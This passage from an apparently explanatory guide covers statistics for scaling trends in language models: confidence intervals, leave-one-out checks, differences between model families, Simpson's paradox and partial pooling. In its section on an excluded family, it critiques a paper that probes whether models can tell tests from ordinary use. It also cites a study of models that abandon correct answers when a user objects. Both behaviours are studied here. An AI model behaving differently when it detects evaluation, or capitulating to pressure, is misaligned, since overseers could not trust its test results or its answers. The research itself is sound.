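| 5 models, 4,000 questions | 1.44 | ±4.6 |
| 5 models, unlimited questions | 1.36 | ±4.3 |
| 10 models (two at each size), 400 questions | 1.45 | ±3.3 |

Ten models on the original test give a narrower confidence interval than five models on a test with unlimited questions, mainly because the t multiplier falls from 3.18 with five models to 2.31 with ten. The second model at each size must be trained separately, because a lightly modified copy of the first adds much less information, as a later section explains.

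In practice, question errors aren't independent, because all the models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers every score and moves the whole line down without changing its slope. Researchers can calculate the question error of the slope directly, since the slope is a weighted sum of the scores. In Family A it is

−0.4 × 30 − 0.2 × 41 + 0 × 44 + 0.2 × 57 + 0.4 × 58 = 14.4

Applying these weights to the five models' answers on each question gives one slope per question. The standard deviation of these slopes, divided by √q, is the question error of the overall slope. It measures how much the overall slope would change if the same five models took another version of the test. It can be tiny even when five other models would give a very different slope.

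### Four Qwen3 models with narrow error bars

Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, report intervals of this first kind. In their benchmark, models read a paper about a data set and fill in 30 fields describing it. Ten core fields take short facts, such as the name and licence, and the other 20 take mostly longer answers, such as how the data were collected. To isolate the effect of size, they tested four Qwen3 models on the same 66 papers. The table gives the models' scores in percent, with trend lines fitted for this report to the nominal model sizes.

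| Fields | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B | Slope | R² | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 37.6 | 43.1 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 17.0 | 0.99 | 11.7 to 22.4 |
| 20 mostly longer fields | 27.2 | 35.8 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 22.8 | 0.99 | 15.7 to 30.0 |
| 10 core fields | 58.6 | 57.7 | 65.9 | 61.5 | 5.1 | 0.28 | −19.7 to 30.0 |

The published interval for each overall score extends about 2 points either side. Arda and colleagues got these intervals by resampling the papers 2,000 times, so the intervals show how the scores of these four models might change with other papers, but not how another 8B model would score. The slope depends on differences between models, and it is uncertain by more than 5 points either way despite an R² of 0.99.

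Arda and colleagues conclude that the gain with size comes almost entirely from the longer fields. This is true between the 4B and 32B models, where the longer fields improved by 21.2 points and the core fields by 2.9. The evidence for size in general is much weaker, because the interval for the core fields includes slopes as steep as 30. The difference between the two slopes is 17.7, with an interval of −13 to 49. The 32B model also had different post-training from the other three, as described above. Without that model, the overall slope is 19.4.

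An interval that counts only one source of variation gives a lower bound on the real margin of error, as *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) points out. That study found that rewording a counting task changed the success rate, though the wording should have made no difference. A paper should therefore say which sources of variation its intervals cover. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, states that its intervals leave out the uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the laws.

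### Small fits in a brain-alignment study

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with brain scans of people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. The alignment score is high if objects that produce similar activity inside a model also produce similar activity in the brain. Across 24 instruction-tuned models, alignment with one brain network rose with model size (r = 0.55).

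They also looked within two model families, partly to hold training data and architecture roughly constant. The intervals in the table use Fisher's transformation, the standard approximation for a correlation coefficient.

| Family | Models | r | p | Approximate 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 5 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | 6 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.28 to 0.99 |

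Both results are positive, which makes a positive trend more credible than either would alone. But the Gemma 3 correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to almost perfect, and its slope is uncertain by 89% in either direction. The scans came from more than 160 people. Scanning more people would measure each model's alignment more precisely, but the trend would still be based on only five Gemma models. Those models also differ in how much text they were trained on, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of size.

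Ismayilzada and colleagues warn that the Qwen2.5 result is sensitive to the two largest models. They say that four of the six models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, but their list has only three below that size and one with 14 billion. If they used plain parameter counts, the 72B model has a leverage of 0.85, so the fitted line is almost certain to pass close to it. On a logarithmic axis, its leverage would be 0.49.

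Their checks on the full set of 24 models are more thorough than most. When they left out one model at a time, the correlation with size stayed between 0.45 and 0.61. The rank correlation was 0.65, so a few extreme values don't explain the result. The correlation between alignment and the models' own creativity scores was less stable. It was 0.52 on the raw values, but it fell to 0.40 without the smallest model and was only 0.26 on ranks.

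The choice among analyses remains a concern. Ismayilzada and colleagues summarised a model's activity over the words of a prompt in two ways. The main correlation with size uses one summary and the correlation with creativity uses the other, and each was weaker with the alternative. They corrected their p-values for three tests, which gave 0.016 for size and 0.036 for creativity. Counting both summaries would make six tests and double these values to 0.032 and 0.072, leaving only the size result significant.

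### One badly behaved model

Choshen and colleagues studied fits to a few models, using training records from 485 models to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws. Each law predicted the loss of a family's largest model from smaller ones. A single anomalous model in the fit could cause large errors. In the Pythia family, adding a larger model to the fit sometimes made the prediction worse, and they cite Pythia 2.8B as an example. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start can change the loss by up to about 4%, so they treat that as the smallest error to expect from a scaling law.

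Adding models, even small ones, generally helped because each bad model counted for less. Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet", but that advice doesn't transfer directly to benchmark scores, because their fits used many checkpoints from each training run and loss is a smoother measure than the share of right answers. Family A has only one score for each of its five models, and its slope could be anywhere between 8 and 21.

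They also tried to identify bad models by predicting each one from the others. This failed, because in 58% of cases removing the hardest model to predict harmed the final prediction more than removing any other model. A model was often hard to predict because the remaining models were a poor guide. In Family A, the hardest model to predict is the 100B one, which is also one of the two that most influence the slope. A large error in a leave-one-out test is a reason to look for a fault in that model's evaluation or a difference in its recipe, but it isn't enough reason to delete the model.

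### Checks for five to ten models

The first check is to plot every model with its name and error bars showing the uncertainty from the sample of questions. A bend, a gap in sizes or a single distant point is easier to see in a plot than to infer from R². In Family A, the residuals alternate in sign from one size to the next, so they give no evidence of a bend, although five points could reveal only a strong bend.

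The next check is to leave out each model in turn and report the range of slopes, which is 12.8 to 16.8 for Family A. Another check uses only the rank order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on the exact shape of the trend. Five scores can fall in 120 orders, so if size makes no difference, the probability that they rise or fall perfectly with size is 2 in 120, or 0.017. With four models it is 2 in 24, or 0.083, so even a perfect order can't reach the 5% level.

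Intervals should use the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Bootstrapping, which refits the line to many random resamples of the data, is less reliable with so few points. When whole models are resampled, about a third of the resamples will lack the largest one. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) notes that such resamples lose the only constraint on the upper end of the fit, which makes the intervals too wide. Resampling the residuals makes the intervals too narrow. For Family A, it gives a standard error of 1.59 instead of 2.05, and an interval of about ±3.1 instead of ±6.5.

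Finally, researchers should state the smallest slope that their data could have detected. Miller gives a formula for the smallest detectable difference between two models, and *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026) asks a similar question about which nearby exponents a data set could rule out. For a trend line with few models, an approximate version of Miller's formula with t multipliers is

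smallest detectable slope = (t for 95% confidence + t for 80% power) × standard error

Power is the chance of finding a significant result when the effect is real. With three degrees of freedom, the two multipliers are 3.18 and 0.98. Researchers using Family A could detect slopes as small as about 8.5 points per tenfold increase in size. With the same number of models between 5 and 20 billion parameters, they could detect only slopes above about 28 points. Researchers who can roughly estimate the scatter can calculate this before they run the test, while they can still add a smaller or larger model.

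## Why one family's trend may not hold for others

Testing more Family A models on more questions could make the estimate of that family's slope precise, but it wouldn't show how performance changes with size in another developer's models. Those models may improve faster, more slowly or not at all.

### The case for a single family

Models in one family usually share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a chat template, an architecture and much of their training data. Comparing only these models removes many differences that would otherwise be mixed up with the effect of size. For example, the 15-point gap in factual recall between OLMo 2 32B and Qwen2.5-32B can't affect the slope of a line fitted only to Qwen2.5 models. If the training recipe also stays the same across sizes, the slope approximates the effect of size under that recipe.

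A trend fitted to one model family depends on how that family was trained. Its training data may contain an unusual amount of mathematics, or even the test questions, and the effect of model size could be different in a family trained without them.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) shows how a conclusion from one developer's models can fail. The study examined judges, which are language models that grade other models' output, and measured how much their verdicts changed when the instructions were reworded. An earlier version used three judges from one developer and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. On any one task, the three judges' stability scores differed by only 0.014 to 0.122.

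With 25 judges from eight developers, the differences grew to between 0.122 and 0.270, about as large as the differences between tasks. The first comparison had mostly measured how similar three related models were, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the conclusion.

### The same form with a different slope

In the mildest failure, a trend keeps its shape in other families but its slope changes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study from Anthropic, trained probes on 20 base models from five families. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, for example to detect harmful requests. To compare families, the study used probes that separate true statements from false ones, such as statements about whether a person served in the US Army or the Marine Corps.

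They defined the probe's error as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one in the right order, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. With a million labelled examples, the error followed a power law in each family:

error = A × N^(−α)

Each doubling of model size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−α). A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so each value in the last column is the fourth power of the value to its left.

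| Family | Models | Sizes | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Error multiplied by, per sixteenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | E2B to 31B | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 0.75 |

If a model's error is 0.20, making the model 16 times larger would reduce the error to 0.07 at Qwen3.5's rate but only to 0.15 at Ministral 3's.

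The Qwen2.5 slope is fairly precise. Its exponent α is 0.22 with a standard error of 0.02, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.89 for the factor per doubling. The estimates for Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 all fall outside this interval. The interval describes the uncertainty about Qwen2.5, and applying it to other families would be wrong more often than right. Even later models from the same developer can differ, since Qwen2.5's factor is closer to OLMo 3's than to Qwen3.5's.

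The slopes for the other four families are less certain because each comes from two to four models. OLMo 3 has only two models, which is too few to test the fit. The Ministral 3 models cover less than a fivefold range of sizes, and the fitted error falls by only 15% over that range. The evidence that families share a power law therefore comes mainly from Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

Wu and Wei fit the constants separately for each family, using its smaller models to predict the next larger one. Their predictions are within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A team with a new family can reuse the formula but has to measure the slope for that family.

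### A trend in one family and none in another

A more serious failure is a trend that disappears in another family. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested whether models draw the inferences that people draw from weak words. Someone who hears that a movie is good may conclude that it isn't excellent, and Cho counted a model as correct if it preferred that conclusion. When Cho asked for the judgement in a written prompt, accuracy generally rose with size among three Flan-T5 models but showed no consistent trend among three Qwen2 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters).

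The difference between the two families could also be due to model size or chance. All three Flan-T5 models have fewer than 1 billion parameters, so the two families barely overlap in size. Even if size had no effect, the scores of three models would rise in order of size one time in six.

The Qwen2 models may also have reached a ceiling. When the prompt offered both conclusions side by side, several of their scores were close to 100%, which left little room for scores to rise with model size. These high scores don't show that the models reason as people do. People readily infer "not all" from "some", but less readily infer "not hot" from "warm". In eight of nine combinations of model and prompt, Qwen2's accuracy didn't vary with how readily people draw the inference. The models may have preferred one kind of answer. If so, the test doesn't measure the same thing in both families.

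Usama and Chang (2026) compared more families in *The System Prompt Illusion*. They measured the percentage of a model's layers whose activations change noticeably when it receives a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message, such as "you are a Python programmer". The table gives this percentage, averaged over 20 prompts.

| Family | 2B to 3B | 7B to 9B | 14B | 32B | 70B to 72B |
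|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 35.7 | 59.4 | – | – | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 13.9 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 46.2 | 45.2 | – | – | – |

Usama and Chang conclude that the share keeps rising with size in Llama but levels off in Qwen2.5 after 14 billion parameters, though their results show a weaker contrast. From the 7B–9B models to the largest, the share rose by 4.8 points in Llama and 2.2 in Qwen2.5, and the reported standard deviations for those two Llama models are about 6 points. In both families, the share changed mostly at smaller sizes. The middle Llama model is Nemotron-Nano-8B, a Llama 3.1 model that Nvidia trained further. Without it, the Llama trend is based on only two models.

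The families differ much more clearly in level. Six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family, range from 17.9% for Qwen2.5-7B to 68.8% for OLMo 2 7B. That 51-point spread is about three times the rise across the whole Qwen2.5 family, from 3.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 20.1% at 72 billion. For this measure, a model's family is more informative than its size.

A straight line fitted to the six Qwen2.5 models would also hide the levelling off. Its slope is 8.4 points per tenfold increase in model size, with an R² of 0.71, but the last tenfold increase added only 2.2 points.

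### A family left out

If researchers leave out a model family in which a trend fails, readers may never learn of the failure. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to study whether models tell a test from ordinary use. It reports a power law across 15 models from four families: Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but excluded them from the main analysis.

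The stated reason is that Qwen showed "anomalous awareness patterns", which the researchers connect with earlier reports of reasoning artefacts and benchmark contamination, meaning that a model saw test questions during training. An appendix shows the signal did not grow with size in Qwen2.5, and the best probes generally read later layers than in the other families.

The reason for the exclusion is not convincing as it stands. The contamination study that the paper cites, discussed below, found memorised mathematics problems, not the data used for these probes. The exclusion was also inconsistent, because Gemma 3 27B departed from its family's trend too but stayed in the analysis. The paper itself compares that model's unusual early peak, at layer 3, with one at layer 2 in Qwen2.5-32B.

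Excluding a family after seeing its results makes it more likely that the remaining families agree by chance. Suppose size has no effect, so the scores in each family are equally likely to rise or fall with size. The chance that four families chosen in advance all rise is 1 in 16, or 6%. If researchers instead test five families and may drop one that doesn't fit, they can report four rising families whenever at least four of the five rise. The chance of that is 6 in 32, or 19%.

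Excluding Qwen also removes evidence about how often the trend fails. Anyone applying the trend to a new family needs to know that one of the five families tested so far did not follow it. The paper at least discloses the exclusion and shows the Qwen results, so readers can take them into account.

The four remaining families provide only weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that size matters more than family. The paper names just ten models from them. GPT-OSS has one, which can't show a trend within the family, and Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 have two each. Gemma 3 has the other five, but the largest is the outlier.

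Researchers can have good reasons to exclude a family. They should set the exclusion rule before they see the trend, apply it to every family, and report the fit with and without the excluded models. A rule for contamination could set a maximum share of test questions that a model can complete from memory.

### Why families differ

A family's training data can give it results that other families don't share, as with Qwen2.5. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each mathematics problem and asked them to continue. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the models reproduced the rest word for word.

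| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen got 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score therefore partly measures memorization instead of the mathematical reasoning the benchmark is meant to test.

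Contamination could change a trend's slope as well as its level. Larger models can store more, so larger Qwen2.5 models may have memorised more of MATH-500. That would steepen their trend on this benchmark but not on newer ones, and Llama's trend would hardly change. Wu and colleagues compared only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they didn't test this.

Families also respond differently to further training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced these rewards with useless ones, such as random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models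 gained little from the useless rewards or got worse.

Models within a family generally behaved alike, which Shao and colleagues attribute to similar pretraining data. Smaller models were less likely to gain from random rewards, perhaps because they retain less from pretraining. Someone who studied only Qwen2.5 might therefore find that training with random rewards works better in larger models and wrongly expect the same of other families.

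Researchers disagree about why Qwen improves. In their revised paper, Shao and colleagues point to a limit that the training algorithm places on each update. This limit can strengthen habits a model already has, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code in its solutions without running it, and the share of answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90% during training.

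Using code more often can explain only part of the gain. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. If those rates stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points (0.25 × 32.9), well short of the actual 21.4.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to contamination. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. They also found that Qwen's base models score much lower with the official chat template, so much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model back to the score it already had without the template. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with contamination playing a role. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but none of the substitute rewards added more than 4.5 points on the newer AIME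 2025.

However, long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than novelty, so the arithmetic experiment doesn't rule out the other explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also points to memorised answers, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question. The survey also describes a similar contrast between families. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% had reversed rewards.

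Training recipes also differ in other ways, including the token counts and distillation described earlier. Even within Google's Gemma series, the share of layers affected by system prompts in the 2B model rose from 33.3% in the first generation to 46.2% in the second. Within Gemma 2, going from 2 to 9 billion parameters left that share almost unchanged.

### A trend that replicates

Factual recall is the best example of a trend that holds across families. Li's line through 93 open-weight models from 19 developers has an R² of 0.91. The three Llama models in the earlier table of question tiers have a slope of about 18 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 for the whole set.

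When Li estimated each model's size from a line fitted to the other 92 models, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. This check is useful, but the fit usually still included other models from the same family. Leaving out all of one developer's models at a time would better test whether the line holds for a new family.

The storage argument is one reason to expect this trend in any family, because capacity grows with the number of parameters regardless of who trains the model. Another is that developers train on much of the same public text. Both reasons apply less clearly to system prompts and to inferences from weak words.

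A trend can also appear to replicate because of how researchers chose the questions. On the 115 problems from Hakim's study described earlier, small models beat large ones within several families. Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters scored 62–83%, and the 32B model scored 40%. But Hakim had chosen these problems because small models did better on them, which partly explains why the families agreed. A fair test would use results from some families to select the problems and then measure the trend in others.

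### How many families, and which ones

The number of families needed depends on the claim. The table assumes that the families are independent and that each shows a clear rise or fall with size. The middle column gives the chance that they would all rise or all fall if size had no effect. The last column gives the largest share of exceptions among all families that is compatible, at the 95% level, with seeing none in the sample.

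| Families tested, all rising | Chance of such agreement | Possible share of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 45% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 14% |

A result significant at the 5% level requires at least six families if they all agree, or nine if one of them disagrees. Even then, the result supports a claim about most families, not all.

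The average trend across families is much easier to establish than a trend that any new family will follow. Across the five families in the probe study, the average exponent is 0.245, with a standard deviation of 0.12. On average, each doubling of model size therefore multiplies the error by 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.94. For one new family, the prediction interval is 0.65 to 1.09, which includes factors above 1, meaning that the error grows with size. With the same average and spread, it would take about 50 families to bring the upper end of the prediction interval below 1.

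Measuring more model sizes within one family hardly helps predict the trend in another. The exponent's standard deviation between families is 0.12, six times the standard error of Qwen2.5's exponent. Even if Qwen2.5's exponent were known exactly, it would predict another family's exponent poorly. The next section shows how to estimate a common slope and the differences between families together.

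The variety of models matters as much as their number. The 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested come from only five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Two generations from one developer, or a model and another company's modified version of it, should count as less than two independent families. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their 25 judges by developer, the standard errors became 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and two of their four effects no longer clearly exceeded the smallest size they considered meaningful. They also cite a study in which nine judges from seven families provided only about two judges' worth of independent information, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

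There is no accepted rule for choosing a representative sample of models, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out. A reasonable sample would include models from developers with different data and tuning methods, and at least one family with fully public training data, such as OLMo. Each family should have three or more sizes, and the size ranges should overlap. Without overlap, an apparent difference between families may be due to model size.

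Researchers who test only one family can still publish a useful result if they name the family in the claim. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested three Qwen3 judges and concluded only that size did not predict stability within that family on their tests. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist in which researchers state whether their main claims depend on a result generalising, as they do when they attribute an ability to a set of models. If the budget allows only two more models, testing the smallest and largest from another developer would give a first check of whether the trend has the same direction.

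## Fitting several model families together

Benchmark papers usually have scores from several model families, and the slope they report depends on what the analyst allows to differ between families. In the example below, the same eight scores give slopes of 6.0, 9.4, 13.0 and 14.4 points per tenfold increase in model size.

### Three fits to eight models

The example adds an invented Family B, with three models, to the five models of Family A.

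| Size in billions of parameters | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 30 | 41 | 44 | 57 | 58 |
| Family B | 50 | 53 | 56 | – | – |

The table below compares three ways of fitting these scores.

| Fit | Slope per tenfold | 95% interval | R² | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line through all eight models | 9.4 | −0.8 to 19.5 | 0.46 | What score goes with this size if the family is unknown? |
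| One intercept per family, common slope | 13.0 | 7.8 to 18.2 | 0.91 | How much do scores rise with size within a family, on average? |
| One line per family | A: 14.4, B: 6.0 | A: 9.5 to 19.3, B: −5.0 to 17.0 | 0.95 | How much do scores rise with size in this family? |

The intervals in the last row are based on the assumption that scores scatter equally in both families. This makes Family A's interval narrower than when Family A is fitted alone. The assumption is necessary for Family B because its three scores lie exactly on a line, so fitting it alone would give an interval of zero width, which is unjustified with only three models.

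With a common slope, Family B scores 13.5 points higher than Family A at every size (95% interval 6.4 to 20.6). Family A would need about 11 times as many parameters to close that gap (10^(13.5 ÷ 13.0)). With separate lines, the gap falls from 18.4 points at 1 billion parameters to 10.0 at 10 billion.

The R² of 0.91 in the second fit includes variation from the gap between the families, so it isn't the share associated with size. A paper that adds family intercepts and credits the whole R² to size overstates how much of the variation size accounts for.

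The two families' slopes differ by 8.4 points, with an interval of −3.7 to 20.5. Eight models are too few to show whether the slopes really differ. They also don't justify calling the slopes equal, because the interval includes differences larger than either slope.

### How pooling can reverse a trend

The single line is flatter than the common slope because it also compares the families with each other. Family A averages 46 points at a mean log size of 1, and Family B averages 53 points at a mean log size of 0.5. A line through those two averages falls by 14 points per tenfold increase. The slope of the single line is a weighted average of the slope within families and the slope between them:

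0.865 × 13.0 + 0.135 × (−14.0) = 9.4

The weights are the shares of the spread in log size that lie within and between families. The comparison between families gets more weight when their average sizes differ more.

Slightly different data can change the sign of the single line's slope. Suppose Family B scored 20 points higher at every size, and the sample included only the three largest models of Family A. Scores would still rise within both families, by 14.0 and 6.0 points per tenfold increase in size, but the single line would fall by 8.0. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It could happen with language models if a sample combined large models from an old generation with small models from a much better new one.

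Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, examined whether languages with more speakers have a larger number of distinct speech sounds. The correlation across 1,182 languages was 0.39, but it was 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. The pooled correlation therefore came from differences between families, which Jäger attributes to geography and historical events.

Analysts can estimate the two slopes separately by splitting log size into two predictors. Let x̄_f be the average of x, or log10(N), in family f:

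score = a + b_within × (x − x̄_f) + b_between × x̄_f

For Families A and B, b_within is 13.0 and b_between is −14.0. If the two estimates differ this much, the families differ in something besides size, and the slope of a single line fitted to both poorly predicts how benchmark scores change when a developer makes a model larger.

### Family terms and partial pooling

The three fits in the table correspond to three formulas:

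- One line: score = a + b × x
- Family intercepts: score = a_f + b × x
- Family intercepts and slopes: score = a_f + b_f × x

The formula with family intercepts has one intercept for each family and one common slope. A family with a single model doesn't affect the slope, because its intercept can match any score. The common slope is an average of the families' slopes, weighted by the spread of each family's log sizes. That spread is five times as large in Family A as in Family B, so the common slope is (5 × 14.4 + 6.0) ÷ 6 = 13.0.

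Fitting a separate line to each family requires two constants per family, and a family needs at least three models before its scatter around the line can be estimated. Separate lines describe families with many sizes well, but their slopes are unstable for families with few sizes.

Partial pooling is a compromise between a common slope and separate ones. It treats the families' slopes as draws from a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation τ. Each family's estimate then moves towards the common mean, and the less precise its own slope, the further it moves:

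estimate for family f = w_f × own slope + (1 − w_f) × b

w_f = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE_f²)

SE_f is the standard error of the family's own slope, about 1.8 for Family A and 4.0 for Family B. Statisticians call such models mixed-effects or hierarchical models. The table shows the estimates for three values of τ.

| τ, in points per tenfold | Common mean b | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
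| 4 | 11.2 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 6.6 |

Family B's estimate almost halves as τ goes from 1 to 10, but two families are too few to estimate τ well. Even if both slopes were known exactly, the true τ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 32 times its estimate. With five families the range is 0.6 to 2.9 times, and with ten it is 0.7 to 1.8 times. With few families, software often estimates τ as zero, which is equivalent to assuming that all families have the same slope. Below about ten families, analysts should show results for several values of τ or avoid partial pooling.

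Partial pooling of intercepts also assumes that a family's advantage is unrelated to the sizes of its models. Family B breaks this assumption because it scores higher and its models are smaller. A fit with partially pooled intercepts would give a slope between 9.4 and 13.0, depending on how strongly it pooled the intercepts. Including x̄_f as a predictor, as in the formula above, avoids this bias.

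### Related models are not independent observations

An ordinary regression calculates standard errors as if the models' residuals were independent. Suppose someone adds a lightly tuned copy of every Family A model, and each copy scores exactly the same as the original. The slope stays at 14.4 and R² at 0.94, but the slope's 95% interval shrinks from 7.9–20.9 to 11.5–17.3 even though the copies add no information. If the residuals of each pair correlated at 0.9 instead of 1, the copies would reduce the true standard error by only 2.5%, compared with 29% for the same number of independently trained models.

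Distillation and pruning can also make models of different sizes related. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran into this problem in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, when they studied models that give up a correct answer after a user objects. They looked for a direction in each model's activations that separates giving in from holding firm, and measured the separation by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

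In Llama, AUROC rose gradually, from 0.57 at 1 billion parameters to 0.66 at 3 billion and 0.71 at 8 billion. In Qwen2.5, it was 0.63 at 1.5 billion, 0.62 at 3 billion, 0.78 at 7 billion and 0.72 at 14 billion. Meta derived the two smaller Llama models partly from the 8B model. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore say that the three models "are not independent scale points", and that the gradual rise may partly reflect what the smaller models inherited from the 8B model. Qwen2.5's developers pretrained each size separately, so its results are better evidence about scale, although the models still share a developer and much of their data.

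Anthropologists and linguists call this Galton's problem. Two languages may share a feature because both inherited it from a common ancestor, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence. Biologists have the same problem with related species, and linguists have borrowed their methods for dealing with it.

Family intercepts solve only part of the problem. As Jäger points out, they treat Spanish and Portuguese as no more closely related than Spanish and Greek, and they assume the same degree of relatedness in young families as in old ones. Instead, Jäger adds a family tree to the model and lets the similarity between two languages fade with their distance on it:

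covariance = v × e^(−λ × distance)

Here v is the variance of the feature, and λ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Jäger also tested whether languages that use prefixes tend to put words such as "in" before the noun. The correlation within families was too uncertain to interpret with family terms alone (−0.67 to 0.98), but clearly positive with the tree, at 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62). For speakers and speech sounds, adding the tree made the slight negative correlation within families indistinguishable from zero.

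A similar analysis of language models needs a measure of how closely they are related, and developers often don't publish their models' origins. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, estimate relatedness from outputs. They give two models the same unfinished texts, sample each model's continuation many times and compare the first four characters. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each continuation in the two models' answers,

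similarity = sum of P₁ × P₂ ÷ √(sum of P₁² × sum of P₂²)

distance = −ln(similarity)

The sums run over all texts and continuations. About 128 texts with 32 samples each gave a good balance between precision and the amount of sampling. Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. It largely grouped them by family, and it recovered the known family tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B. It also placed OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model close together, probably because they trained on similar web text. The distance therefore reflects shared data as well as descent, which is useful here because both can make models' errors similar.

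Yax and colleagues then predicted benchmark scores from the similarities, leaving out one family at a time. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.68 on average, which they describe as explaining 48% of the variance. But correlation ignores constant errors, so the correlation within a new family would be the same if every prediction for it were 15 points too low. The method groups Llama models by size as well as version, so the result doesn't show how much relatedness adds to what size already predicts. To adjust a trend line, researchers could put these distances into the covariance formula, as long as they check that models with similar outputs also have similar residuals on the test in question.

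A simpler way to account for related models is to bootstrap whole families instead of single models. Each resample draws families at random with replacement and keeps all their models. The spread of the slopes fitted to these resamples reflects differences between families without assuming how models within a family are related.

Resampling families fails when there are few of them. With Families A and B, the common-slope fit can give only three results: 14.4 when A is drawn twice, 6.0 when B is drawn twice, and 13.0 when both are drawn. Five families give 126 combinations, but each family is missing from a third of the resamples, and the interval for the average slope is still more than a third too narrow. With few families, it is better to calculate one slope per family and use a t-interval for their average, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of families minus one.

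### Observational scaling laws and their successors

The fits so far use one benchmark at a time. If the same families have taken many benchmarks, researchers can use the results on one to help estimate the others. Ruan and colleagues did this in their observational scaling laws, which assume that a few capabilities lie behind all the benchmarks and that every family shares them. Let S be a model's capabilities and C its training compute:

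S = θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

logit of the error rate on a task = β × S + α

Only the first equation depends on the model family. The slope θ_f describes how efficiently a family turns compute into capabilities, and ν_f is its starting level. The second equation is the same for every family, so two models with equal capabilities should get the same score on a new task even if they come from different families.

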